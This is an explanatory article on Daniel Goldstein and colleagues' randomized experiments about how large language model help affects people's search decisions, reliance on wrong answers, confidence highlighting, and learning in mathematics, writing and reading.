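# Daniel G. Goldstein's experiments on generative AI and human judgment

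## Who Goldstein is and how the experiments are built

Daniel G. Goldstein is a cognitive psychologist at Microsoft Research in New York City. Since 2023 he and his colleagues have published randomized experiments on how help from a large language model (LLM) affects people's decisions, learning and discussions. An LLM, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and writes or revises text. The experiments address when people rely too much on LLMs and when they benefit from their help.

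### Career and collaborators

According to his online curriculum vitae, Goldstein earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1993 and a doctorate in psychology at the University of Chicago in 1997. His supervisor was Gerd Gigerenzer, according to the introduction to an interview with Goldstein by Kalaidos FH, a Swiss university of applied sciences. Gigerenzer is a German psychologist who holds that simple rules of thumb often serve people well. In papers published in 1996 and 2002, the two developed one such rule, the recognition heuristic. When asked which of two cities is larger, someone who has heard of only one picks that one. The rule ignores nearly all the available information, and it works wherever the larger cities are also the better-known ones.

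Goldstein worked with Eric Johnson of Columbia University on defaults, the options that take effect when a person does nothing. Their paper "Do defaults save lives?" (2003) reported that far more people count as organ donors in countries where the law presumes consent than in countries where they must sign up. An LLM's answer is somewhat like a default, since the user can accept it without further effort.

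Goldstein taught marketing at London Business School and worked at Yahoo Research before he joined Microsoft in 2012. He has been a Partner Research Manager there since 2025 and says he oversees two research areas, Economics & Computation and Computational Social Science. He also sits on the academic advisory board of Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public policy, according to his Microsoft Research profile, *Dan Goldstein*.

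Goldstein's regular collaborators on the LLM work are Jake Hofman and David Rothschild, both at the New York lab. Students, visitors and outside colleagues led most of the experiments, and Goldstein is first author of none. In these fields, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last is often a senior researcher. Sofia Eleni Spatharioti is first author of the experiments on search, Harsh Kumar of those on mathematics, Benjamin Lira of those on writing, Pia Kreijkes of a study of reading in secondary schools, and Mohammed Alsobay of the one on group decisions. Hofman is last author on the search and mathematics papers, and Goldstein is last author on the group-decision paper.

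### The common design

In the undated Kalaidos FH interview, which evidently predates today's LLM tools, Goldstein explained why he prefers experiments to the records companies routinely collect. He said that transaction logs and web logs are correlational and that it is hard to draw causal conclusions from them. He contrasted this "big data" with "smart data", meaning the results of randomized experiments.

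The objection also applies to AI. Suppose that students who use an LLM get worse marks than those who don't. The LLM may have harmed them, or weaker students may have turned to it for help. Random assignment removes this ambiguity. A computer decides at random who gets which kind of help, so the groups don't otherwise differ on average, and any sizable difference in their results must come from the help.

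Most of the LLM experiments follow one template. The researchers begin with a task that has a known best answer, or at least a result they can score, such as choosing the car that meets a stated requirement or solving a mathematics problem. They assign participants at random to different kinds of help. Then they either look at what people do when the AI's answer is wrong, or take the AI away and give everyone an unaided test. (The experiment with an LLM as facilitator of group discussions needs neither, because the group's own decision is the result.)

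*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, an early report of the search experiments, is an example of the version with errors. This version measures overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong and the person could have checked it or done better without it. It needs a comparison group without the LLM, because people who use the LLM may get a question wrong just because the question is hard. Their errors can be blamed on reliance only if the comparison group does better on the same question.

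The error version can't show whether the tool is worth having, because the researchers decide how often it errs. If an LLM raises accuracy by *g* percentage points on tasks it gets right, lowers it by *l* points on tasks it gets wrong, and gets a share *p* of all tasks wrong, its net effect is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*. With an invented gain of 5 points and loss of 40, the tool does harm overall once it gets more than one task in nine wrong. An experiment can estimate *g* and *l*, but estimating *p* requires knowing how people use the tool in ordinary life, and *p* changes with every new model. A single session also can't show whether people become more cautious after an error has harmed them.

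The unaided test measures what people have learned from practising with the AI. It is a poor guide to how well they would work with the AI still available, which matters more in many jobs. A test taken minutes after practice also does not measure lasting skill.

### A forerunner: apartment prices

Goldstein and Hofman had used much of this design before LLMs became common. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021), which they wrote with Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and one other colleague, tested the popular assumption that people will use a statistical model more sensibly if they can see how it works. The five researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

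Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side using a simple model. Some got a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others got one that used eight facts about each apartment. Half saw the arithmetic ($350,000 per bathroom, $1,000 per square foot and so on), while the rest got a black box that produced only a price. All versions gave the same rounded price for every test apartment but one. For the apartments with matching prices, any differences in what people did came from how the researchers presented the model, not from one model being better.

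The researchers chose one or two apartments that the model would price badly. A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is unusual, and few buyers would pay $350,000 for the third bathroom, but the model adds that amount anyway. Someone who can see the $350,000 on the screen should be in a good position to spot the mistake.

In the first experiment, people who saw the arithmetic instead stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw a black box. Those who saw the arithmetic of the two-factor version were better at predicting the model's output, but they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments. That null result is somewhat informative because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had chosen a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference.

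Participants who had a model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments better than those who had none, but they would have done better still by copying the model's price. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced, people did better without it. So the same participants trusted the model too little when it was right and too much when it was wrong. Advice to trust such a system more, or less, in every case would have reduced one of these errors but increased the other.

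The second experiment cut prices to a tenth and gave much the same results, which rules out confusion over New York prices as the explanation. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimate of every apartment before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could then compute the "weight of advice", |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|, where *u*₁ is the person's first estimate, *m* the model's price and *u*₂ the final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million has given the advice a weight of 0.75. The weight hardly differed between the two-factor model with visible arithmetic and the eight-factor black box, or between the black box and the same prices labeled "Human Expert". This time, showing the arithmetic did not make the model's errors harder to correct.

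The researchers' favoured explanation for why people stayed closer to the model's bad prices when they could see its arithmetic is that a screen full of coefficients distracts them from the apartment itself, and that making an estimate first forces them to look at it. They tested the distraction part in the fourth experiment by showing half the participants a red notice that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the notice, people who saw the arithmetic again stayed closer to the bad price than those who saw a black box. With the notice, everyone corrected more, and the difference between visible arithmetic and black box was no longer statistically significant. Some difference may well remain for the odder of the two apartments (three bathrooms in 350 square feet), where the p-value was 0.10.

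The evidence that transparency can backfire is therefore decent: it did so in three of the four experiments, and the exception led to an explanation that held up when tested. But the evidence is also narrow, because the participants were lay people paid a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, with no bonus for accuracy, and all the failures came from one flaw in one model, which gave too much weight to bathrooms. The red notice worked because the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, whereas a real system would have to detect them. Confidence highlighting, the remedy tested in the search experiments, faces the same difficulty. It uses colour to show how much probability an LLM assigned to the words in its answer.

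Effect size (*d*) is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores scatter. It puts results in dollars, minutes and test marks on one scale. In the paper's first experiment, people who saw the two-factor model's arithmetic rated their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-factor black box. The *d* was 0.23, which the researchers call small. If one drew a person at random from each group, the person who saw the arithmetic would be more confident only about 56 times in 100. In the second experiment, *d* fell to 0.07.

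### Steroids, sneakers and a coach

The apartment study examined errors but not learning. Hofman, Goldstein and Rothschild (2023) proposed a wider scheme in the Harvard Business Review article *A Sports Analogy for Understanding Different Ways to Use AI*, placing uses of AI on a spectrum with three landmarks.

Steroids raise performance now and leave the user worse off later. An example is a student who has to critique a passage, pastes it into ChatGPT and hands in the output. She may never acquire the skill, or may slowly lose it. A good running sneaker makes the runner faster while she wears it and does no harm afterwards. An analyst with survey answers in 20 languages uses an LLM this way when she has it translate them and pick out the themes, but makes the judgments herself. A coach improves the person's own abilities. An IT worker preparing for a certification exam might get practice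 questions and feedback from an LLM, and would still know the material without the LLM.

The three categories differ in what a person can do once the tool is gone, which is what an unaided test measures. Hofman and colleagues admit that the categories are less distinct for AI than for sport, because the same technology can serve as any of them. A spell checker that marks a doubtful word and lets the writer fix it is closer to a coach than one that silently corrects it. In a talk the following month, *Augmenting Human Cognition and Decision Making with AI*, Hofman (2024) used spell check as his example of a steroid, for people who rely on it until they forget how to spell.

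The analogy does not account for an LLM's errors, since running shoes do not occasionally misdirect the runner. Hofman presented LLM-based search (a search tool that answers in LLM-written prose instead of returning a list of links, as traditional search does) as a sneaker, but the search experiments measure speed and accuracy only while people are using the tool. They include no later test without it, so they do not show whether it is a sneaker or a steroid.

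### Views and interests

Goldstein has expressed optimism about technology. In the Kalaidos FH interview, he was asked whether it would improve consumers' decisions or seduce them into debt. He replied that firms that use technology against their customers lose trust and ultimately defeat themselves, and that consumers also gain tools of their own, such as easier price comparison. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025), a forward-looking essay by Goldstein and nine other Microsoft researchers, contains no experiment but is similarly hopeful. It argues that AI agents acting for consumers and businesses could make markets work better by making it easier for consumers and businesses to communicate, though much depends on whether a few large firms control who may deal with whom.

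Microsoft sells AI assistants and runs a search engine, so these researchers study products in which their employer has a stake. In the interview, Goldstein likened basic research there to a professor's job without the teaching and administration, and said the company hoped he would "publish, speak, invent". This is an employee's account, so readers may reasonably want stronger assurance that the research is independent.

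The researchers preregistered all four experiments in the apartment study, meaning they published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, so readers can tell which findings were predicted. They also promised to release data and code on publication. Before the first experiment, they predicted that the groups would differ in correcting the model's mistakes, but not which would do worse. After seeing the result, they preregistered the direction for the second experiment, and it held. They found that the eight-factor model with visible arithmetic gave the worst results of all only by looking at the data afterwards, and they say so.

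The LLM papers have other lead authors, and each needs its own safeguards. Preregistration also doesn't prevent bias in the choice of what to study. A company's researchers could preregister every hypothesis and still test only the uses of AI in which its products were likely to do well. Their willingness to publish unfavorable results counts against that suspicion, including the finding that people with LLM-based search often accepted its mistakes.

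## Choosing a product with LLM-based search

In the spring of 2023, as Microsoft and Google were adding LLMs to their search engines, Goldstein and three colleagues tested how LLM-based search affects people's choice of a car. They first reported two experiments in a preprint, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. The final paper, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), appeared at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction.

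The main results are the same in both versions. The CHI version adds participants' comments, a defence of the decision not to pay participants for accuracy, and the detail that the tool ran at "zero temperature", a setting at which an LLM always gives the same answer to the same query. It omits the preprint's remark that asking the LLM to show its work helped people notice inconsistent numbers. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-3, are now several generations old. Their error rates are out of date, but people's reactions to a wrong answer may have changed less.

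### Experiment 1: links or prose

Participants imagined running an urban delivery service and had to choose between two SUVs. The better one had more cargo space relative to its length, because a delivery vehicle should hold many packages and still be easy to park. Cargo space meant the space behind the driver's seat with all the other seats folded down.

The position of the back seats matters, as some invented figures show. Suppose that with the back seats down, SUV A has 88 cubic feet of cargo space and SUV B has 60. A is 16 feet long and B is 15. A offers 5.5 cubic feet per foot of length and B offers 4, so A is the right choice. With its back seats up, though, A has 40 cubic feet, or 2.5 per foot. A shopper who compares that figure with B's seats-down figure will choose B.

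GPT-3.5 tended to make this mistake about the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, so the researchers used that car in the error task, which came fifth and last. The four routine tasks before it used random pairs of popular SUVs.

The researchers recruited 90 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $4 each. Some used a search engine built on Bing, which returned links, while the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in prose without sources and could not refer back to earlier queries. Everyone could run up to ten searches per task.

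| | Traditional search | LLM-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Query complexity (maximum 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Correct on routine tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the error task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

Query complexity is the number of elements in a query, which can include up to two vehicles, two measurements and one request for a calculation. People using the LLM often asked for the whole comparison at once. Such queries are rare in ordinary search. In Bing's records for the first half of 2022, fewer than one in 200 searches about the best-selling SUVs named two vehicles. People using traditional search did better than their simple queries might suggest, because the links often led to web pages that already compared the two cars.

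On routine tasks, the LLM halved the time with no visible loss of accuracy. The three-point difference in its favour could easily be due to chance. On the error task, it lowered accuracy by 46 points. If both estimates are right, the tool lowers overall accuracy once it gets more than about 6% of tasks wrong. The true threshold could be lower, because the gain on routine tasks may be zero.

The gap on the error task is too large to be due to chance, but the groups were small. The published statistics fit an analysis of 80 people, not 90, with 51 using the LLM and 29 using traditional search, which is an uneven split for random assignment. If people assigned to traditional search, the slower tool, were more likely to give up, those who stayed may have been unusually patient, which would make traditional search look better than it is. Neither version of the paper mentions preregistration.

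### Nobody rechecked

According to the query logs, people chose the wrong car on the last task because the LLM gave them wrong answers. Of the 51 people with the LLM, 30 made a single query. Twenty-three of them got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car, while the other seven got a right answer and chose correctly. Ten people made two queries, and their choices also matched the LLM's answers, with six right and four wrong. The remaining 11 made four or more queries, got accurate answers and chose correctly.

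All 27 people who received a wrong answer acted on it, which is overreliance in the strict sense. None of them asked again about the measurement, although it was abnormally small for a large SUV and they had just spent four tasks looking at cargo figures. They had searches left, and the LLM could give the right figure in response to a differently worded query.

Most of the 23 had pasted the question from the instructions into the search box, while the seven who succeeded with one query had tended to put it in their own words. Participants chose their own queries, and those who reworded the question may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that rewording protects people. But Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they planted false information in an LLM's answers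 and recorded how 77 people used them. Those who let more of the false information into their work copied and pasted in bulk and skipped the initial reading. Some hesitated and asked the LLM a follow-up question, then accepted the false information anyway.

Participants also rated the LLM's results about as reliable as others rated the links (p = 0.91). Spatharioti and colleagues take this as a sign that people were unaware of the errors. The ratings alone are weak evidence for that, because they covered all five tasks, and someone who noticed one bad answer in five might still have given a 4. But the ratings and the absence of any rechecking together make it likely that people were unaware. The ratings also mean that a company could not have found the problem by asking its users how satisfied they were.

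### Experiment 2: colouring the doubtful numbers

The second experiment tested a remedy, confidence highlighting. An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for each possible next token. The researchers went back to the older GPT-3 because OpenAI did not then release these probabilities for GPT-3.5. When an answer contained a measurement such as 47.2, their software looked up the probability of the token "47". Above 50% it coloured the measurement green, and at 50% or below it coloured it red. (For numbers below one it used the digits after the decimal point.)

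All 120 participants used the same LLM-based tool and received a flat $5. One group saw plain text, another saw only the red highlights, and a third group saw highlights in both colours. Each person did two routine tasks and then an error task with the 4Runner.

On the error task, 26% of people chose the right car without highlights, 53% with red highlights only and 58% with red and green. Both improvements are statistically significant, but the five-point difference between the two versions means little in groups of about 40. The experiment had no traditional search group, so the results don't show how much of the original loss in accuracy highlighting recovers.

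The improvement came largely from follow-up queries. Of the 19 people who began by asking for the full comparison and saw no highlights, only two followed up meaningfully, whether the first answer was right or wrong. In the highlighted groups, five of 24 such people followed up on the second task, where the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did on the third, where it was wrong. The red highlighting made people more selective about what they checked rather than more suspicious in general. Even so, about half of them did not follow up on the wrong figure when it was highlighted in red.

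The abstract of the CHI paper is a little generous in saying that highlighting helped "without affecting other outcomes". People with highlights took longer over the error task, as one would hope, but those who saw both colours were also slower on the routine tasks, where there was no error to find. They rated the experience 3.7 on average, against 4.2 for people without highlights (p = 0.06), and a larger sample might well have confirmed that difference.

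### How much the set-up did

Highlighting worked, but the experiment's design favoured it. To control when errors occurred, the researchers gave GPT-3 the true measurements in a hidden prompt for every query except the first one of the error task. That first query often produced a wrong figure, highlighted in red. Rechecking helped by design because later queries included the true measurements. Without them, repeating the same query at zero temperature would normally have returned the same mistake. Outside the laboratory, someone who doubts a number may need to consult a different source, which this tool did not offer.

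Both experiments also relied on one error about one car, so the statistics indicate how other people would respond to that error, but not to errors in general. An invented car model or an absurd price might be easier to spot, and a slightly wrong length might be much harder. The researchers always put the error last, after a series of good answers, because they expected overreliance to be more likely at that point.

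Another limitation is that participants received a flat fee, so those who accepted the first answer earned as much as those who checked it, and finished sooner. Spatharioti and colleagues reply that bonuses can backfire, for instance by tempting people to look up answers outside the experiment, and that weak motivation should affect all groups equally. This is a good defence of the direction of the results but a weaker one of their size. Someone about to spend $40,000 on a car might check the cargo space anyway, so highlighting would help them less.

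### Confident errors and false alarms

A token's probability measures how likely that piece of text is according to the model, not how likely the statement is to be true. If an LLM's training text usually gives the seats-up figure for a car, the model may assign that figure a probability of 90%, and the wrong number would appear in green. In the red-only version it would have no colour, which a user might also take as a sign that it was safe. Experiment 2 was not designed to test this case, in which highlighting could plausibly mislead users more than plain text would.

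False alarms cause the opposite problem. If 50 of 1,000 measurements are wrong, and the software colours 30 of those red along with a tenth of the 950 right ones, users see 125 red numbers, of which only 24% are wrong. The other 20 errors carry no warning. People who check a few red numbers and find nothing wrong will probably stop checking. In Experiment 2, a red number was nearly always worth checking when it mattered, and the session was too short for anyone to learn to ignore the colour.

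To find better signals, Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, distinguish three reasons why an answer may be uncertain, each with its own remedy. Outcome variability means that the outcome varies in the real world. A drive across Manhattan may take 20 minutes one day and 45 another, so a good answer gives a range. Model uncertainty means that the LLM lacks the information, for example about a car released after its training. The response should state this, or the LLM should look the car up. Prompt ambiguity means that the question has more than one reasonable reading. Their test case is a question about an SUV's cargo space that doesn't specify whether the rear seats are up or down. The tool should give both figures or ask which one the user wants, which would be more useful than a red highlight.

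They then tried four ways of detecting the three kinds of uncertainty in GPT-3.5. The single token probability showed "limited promise", because right answers sometimes had low probabilities and wrong ones high. Even if it were perfectly accurate, they could not have used it to identify which kind of uncertainty was present. Asking for 25 guesses in one response did not separate the cases well either. The probabilities of the five likeliest tokens were more useful. Ambiguous questions often produced two peaks, one for each reading, while questions about a fictional car produced low, flat probabilities. Asking 25 separate times, at a higher temperature so that the answers varied, gave similar patterns but required 25 times as many calls to the model. The scenarios were simple ones about cars and driving, and they did not test whether users would make better decisions with the richer signals.

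### Highlights, warnings and sources in later studies

Later experiments have had less encouraging results for highlighting. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw each word shaded red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned lower probabilities. This group agreed with the AI more often than a group without shading (73% against 67%) but was no more accurate (65% against 66%). There was no sign that the extra agreement was limited to correct answers.

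This finding is compatible with Experiment 2, where the conditions favoured highlighting. Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only the few numbers that decided the task, and made sure that red coincided with errors. Villavicencio and colleagues coloured ordinary words and deliberately kept answers in which the model was confident and wrong. That is closer to how a real product would use the same probabilities. Their participants could also search the web, so those without shading already had a way to check. An earlier study of programmers by Vasconcelos and colleagues, from which Spatharioti and colleagues adapted their highlights, also suggests that the model's probabilities are a weak guide to what to highlight. Marking code that people were likely to edit helped more than marking code to which the model gave a low probability.

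A remedy can also reduce overreliance by making people follow the AI less, whether it is right or wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate quantities from pictures, first alone and then with an LLM's advice. The researchers compared a disclaimer, uncertainty highlighting and advice that only implied its answer. These remedies reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

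General warnings, the simplest remedy, seem even less effective. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review the evidence in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and find that their effects are small and mixed. In one randomized trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Such a notice applies equally to every answer, so it gives readers no reason to check one answer rather than another.

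Confident wording, by contrast, can lead people to rely on wrong answers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted GPT-4o in five languages to express how sure it was of its answers. About 15% of the answers it worded with strong certainty were wrong, and people relied heavily on answers worded this way in all five languages. It would help if an LLM wrote "I think" when it was likely to be wrong, but that again requires a good measure of when it is wrong.

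Links to sources have better support. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. They interpret this to mean that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete. Participants in the car experiments had asked for sources, but the researchers could not provide any in 2023 because no suitable tool was open to outside programmers.

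AI search now usually retrieves web pages, summarizes them and links to them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, reach more than two billion users. A user who doubts a cargo figure can often click through to the page it came from, which Experiment 1's participants could not do. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of 55,393 queries, found that the cited pages did not support 11% of 98,020 claims. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a link next to it can reassure people who never open the page.

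## Learning and understanding with AI help

Unlike the search experiments, three other projects by Goldstein and his colleagues, on mathematics, writing and reading, ended with a test that participants took without help. AI help improved learning in mathematics and writing, but pupils remembered less of a text they had studied with an LLM than of one they had taken notes on.

### Mathematics: explanations, right and wrong

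In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (2023), Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's explanations help people learn high-school mathematics. They later added a second experiment and published the paper in 2025 at AIED, a conference on AI in education.

The first experiment had 1,202 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to *Research Roundup*, a blog post by the teaching software company eSpark Learning. They practised on two problems modelled on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, played a game for a minute, and then solved two new, similar problems without help.

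During practice, some participants had to try each problem before they saw the correct answer, while others saw the answer first. The answer appeared alone, with GPT-4's standard explanation, or with an explanation from a customised GPT-4 instructed to act like a human tutor. Combining the two orders with the three formats gave six groups.

In his 2024 talk, Hofman showed how the explanations differed. For one problem, the standard GPT-4 gave a correct but obscure formula, while the customised version suggested choosing a value for an unspecified number. To take an invented example of why this helps, a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%. One can calculate (1 + 0.2)(1 − 0.2) − 1 = −0.04, but it is easier to suppose that the price started at $100, rose to $120 and then fell to $96, which is 4% lower than at the start.

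People who saw explanations did better on the unaided test than those who saw only answers. The benefit was largest for people who had tried the problems first, but explanations also helped those who read them before trying anything. The customised explanations had a small advantage over the standard ones, though Hofman claimed only "directional" evidence for this difference. Participants' accounts of how they solved the test problems suggest that they had adopted the strategies in the explanations.

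Bare answers are a weak comparison, though. A pupil without an LLM might have a teacher or a textbook with worked solutions, so the experiment shows the value of an explanation more than the value of an LLM. A 2024 experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, compared ChatGPT's hints with hints written by human tutors and with no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by about 2% with no help. The tutors' hints produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant. "Equivalent" is too strong a word for that result, because the participants were split across three conditions and four topics, and the experiment could have missed a fair-sized difference.

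In their second experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave some participants explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. They learned less than participants who saw correct explanations but more than those who saw only the correct answers. In the car experiments, a wrong cargo figure was enough to lead people to the wrong choice, but a learner who reads "suppose the price was $100" and then a wrong subtraction can still pick up the method. An explanation that taught a wrong method would presumably harm learning more, and Kumar and colleagues limit their reassurance to "certain types of errors".

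### Writing: learning from one good letter

In *Coach not crutch* (2025, revised February 2026), Lira, Rogers and colleagues studied cover letters for job applications. The title uses the most favourable category in the sports analogy, the coach, who leaves people better at the task.

All participants began by spending two minutes improving a badly written letter. They then had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing: use fewer words, make reading easy, make the text easy to navigate, use enough formatting but no more, and make it easy to respond. The principles come largely from a book that Rogers co-wrote. The next stage was practice on a new letter, followed by a seven-minute test in which everyone rewrote another letter without AI. The researchers paid for good performance on the test and disabled copying and pasting.

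In the main experiment, 2,238 people recruited online either practised with an AI tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the five principles, practised without it, or skipped practice. On the test, those who had used the tool wrote better letters than those who had practised without it (*d* = 0.38). The advantage was about the same a day later (*d* = 0.41), when 87% of participants returned for another test. Yet during practice the AI group typed about a quarter as much, spent slightly less time and reported less effort.

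Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, and 65% wrongly predicted that people would learn more by practising alone than with the tool. In a Gallup survey of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28, 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier and 62% that it makes them learn less. The experiment did find that people put in less effort when they practised with the tool.

A day later, people who had practised alone did no better than people who had not practised at all (*d* = 0.05), even though they had also received one AI-written suggestion on their practice letter. Four minutes of rewriting seems to have taught them almost nothing, so practising alone was a weak comparison for the AI tool, and there was little learning for the tool to displace.

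A further experiment, with 2,997 people, therefore compared the AI tool with stronger alternatives. Everyone rewrote a letter alone and returned the next day to improve it using the AI tool, Google Search, or comments and a rewritten version from one of 49 professional editors, who averaged 25 years of experience. On the unaided test, the AI group scored higher than the Google group (*d* = 0.46) and somewhat higher than the group with an editor's feedback (*d* = 0.20).

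These scores came from GPT-4o, which graded each letter on the five principles that the lesson taught and the tool applied. The grades were fairly reliable. They correlated at 0.70 with those of two human raters, whose grades correlated at 0.74 with each other, and grading by Claude, another company's LLM, gave similar results. But the human raters used the same five principles, so their agreement shows that GPT-4o can recognise a letter that follows those principles, not whether such letters are better.

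As a more independent measure, Lira and colleagues showed other people pairs of test letters from different groups and asked which applicant they would rather interview. In the main experiment, letters by people who had practised with AI were chosen 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised without it and 47% for those who had not practised. If the judges' choices had followed the writing scores, the AI group's letters would have been chosen a little over 60% of the time. The AI group had no advantage over people who had learned from professional editors, as both groups' letters were chosen 51% of the time. The judges were lay people imagining that they were hiring a social media manager, so real recruiters might choose differently. The gain in writing is probably real but smaller than the scores suggest, and only the scores support the claim that AI taught people better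 than editors did.

The last experiment, with 2,003 people, helps explain where the gain came from. Instead of practising, one group looked at a letter that the AI had rewritten, which they could not edit and which was not labelled as AI-written. They did as well on the test as people who had practised with the tool (a difference of *d* = 0.03), although they spent over two minutes less on the practice stage. Both groups scored higher than people who had practised without AI, and still did a day later.

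Lira and colleagues conclude that AI teaches by example, and they stress that it can tailor examples to each learner. Their result makes tailoring look less important, since the people in this group learned from a rewritten version of a letter the researchers had supplied. A good textbook example might have worked equally well. Still, an LLM can produce such examples on demand, which helps someone who has no textbook or can't find the right page. People who searched Google for examples learned less.

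These findings cover only one practice session and the revision of one kind of letter. Some of what people learned may have been fairly superficial, such as shortening a letter and putting qualifications in a bulleted list. Those changes would be enough to raise a score on these principles, and perhaps to please a busy reader.

### Reading: what pupils liked and what they remembered

For the reading study, *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven secondary schools in England and analysed the results of 344.

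Each pupil studied two history passages of just under 400 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Everyone studied one passage with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. For the other passage, one group took notes and a second group had both the chatbot and a notepad. The order was random. Three days later the pupils took a surprise test.

| Average score (maximum) | Group 1: LLM | Group 1: notes | Group 2: LLM | Group 2: LLM and notes |
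|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Literal retention (20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Free recall (50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

Literal retention means remembering what the passage stated, while the comprehension questions required pupils to connect ideas or infer something unstated. Pupils scored higher on all three measures with notes alone than with the LLM alone. The ordinary effect size is about 0.48 for literal retention and 0.36 for comprehension. Kreijkes and colleagues report slightly different values because they divide by the variation in each pupil's difference between passages. Combining notes with the LLM improved much less on using the LLM alone. The gains in comprehension and literal retention only just reached statistical significance, and free recall did not improve.

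One likely reason is that many pupils with both tools didn't write their own notes. For about a quarter of them, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in their notes also appeared in the chatbot's answers, and 16% copied almost everything. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest, but did not test, blocking pasting or letting pupils question the chatbot first and then take notes without it.

Pupils' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them remember. In the group that compared the LLM with notes, 42% preferred the LLM and 27% preferred notes, with the rest undecided or indifferent. The abstract's claim that "most students" preferred the LLM is therefore an exaggeration. On average, pupils in this group also found the LLM more enjoyable and more helpful for learning. In the other group, half preferred combining the LLM with notes and 16% preferred the LLM alone. The mismatch was milder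 in the writing experiments, where people who had practised with AI learned more than those who had practised alone but did not report having learned more.

The test covered only the passages, so it may have missed other things pupils learned from the LLM. In 2,265 of their 4,929 prompts, pupils asked for background or deeper explanation, such as why America was afraid of communism. They questioned whether the LLM could be trusted in only six prompts, which fits the lack of checking in the car experiments.

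Kreijkes and colleagues also had no group that only read the passages, so they can conclude that using an LLM is worse than note-taking, but not that it is worse than reading alone. Pupils were more used to taking notes. About half did so often or always when studying a text, while about 15% used an LLM that often.

Retention matters less for some texts. Someone signing a lease needs to understand it that day and can reread it later. Goldstein lists a study under review, by Mina Lee, Hofman, Rothschild and himself, on whether AI can make legal language understandable to the public. Such help might be valuable even if readers soon forgot the details.

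### Two experiments that found harm

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with a negative result, which was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey took part. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and class notes, another with "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with "GPT Tutor", which had instructions designed to protect learning.

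During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the tools away, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Bastani and colleagues found that these pupils had used it as a "crutch". The harm was largely absent among pupils who had used GPT Tutor, but even that tool did little for lasting skill compared with its large effect on practice grades.

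Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, found something similar among professional programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library the programmers had to learn. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on concepts, reading code and finding bugs, without AI help.

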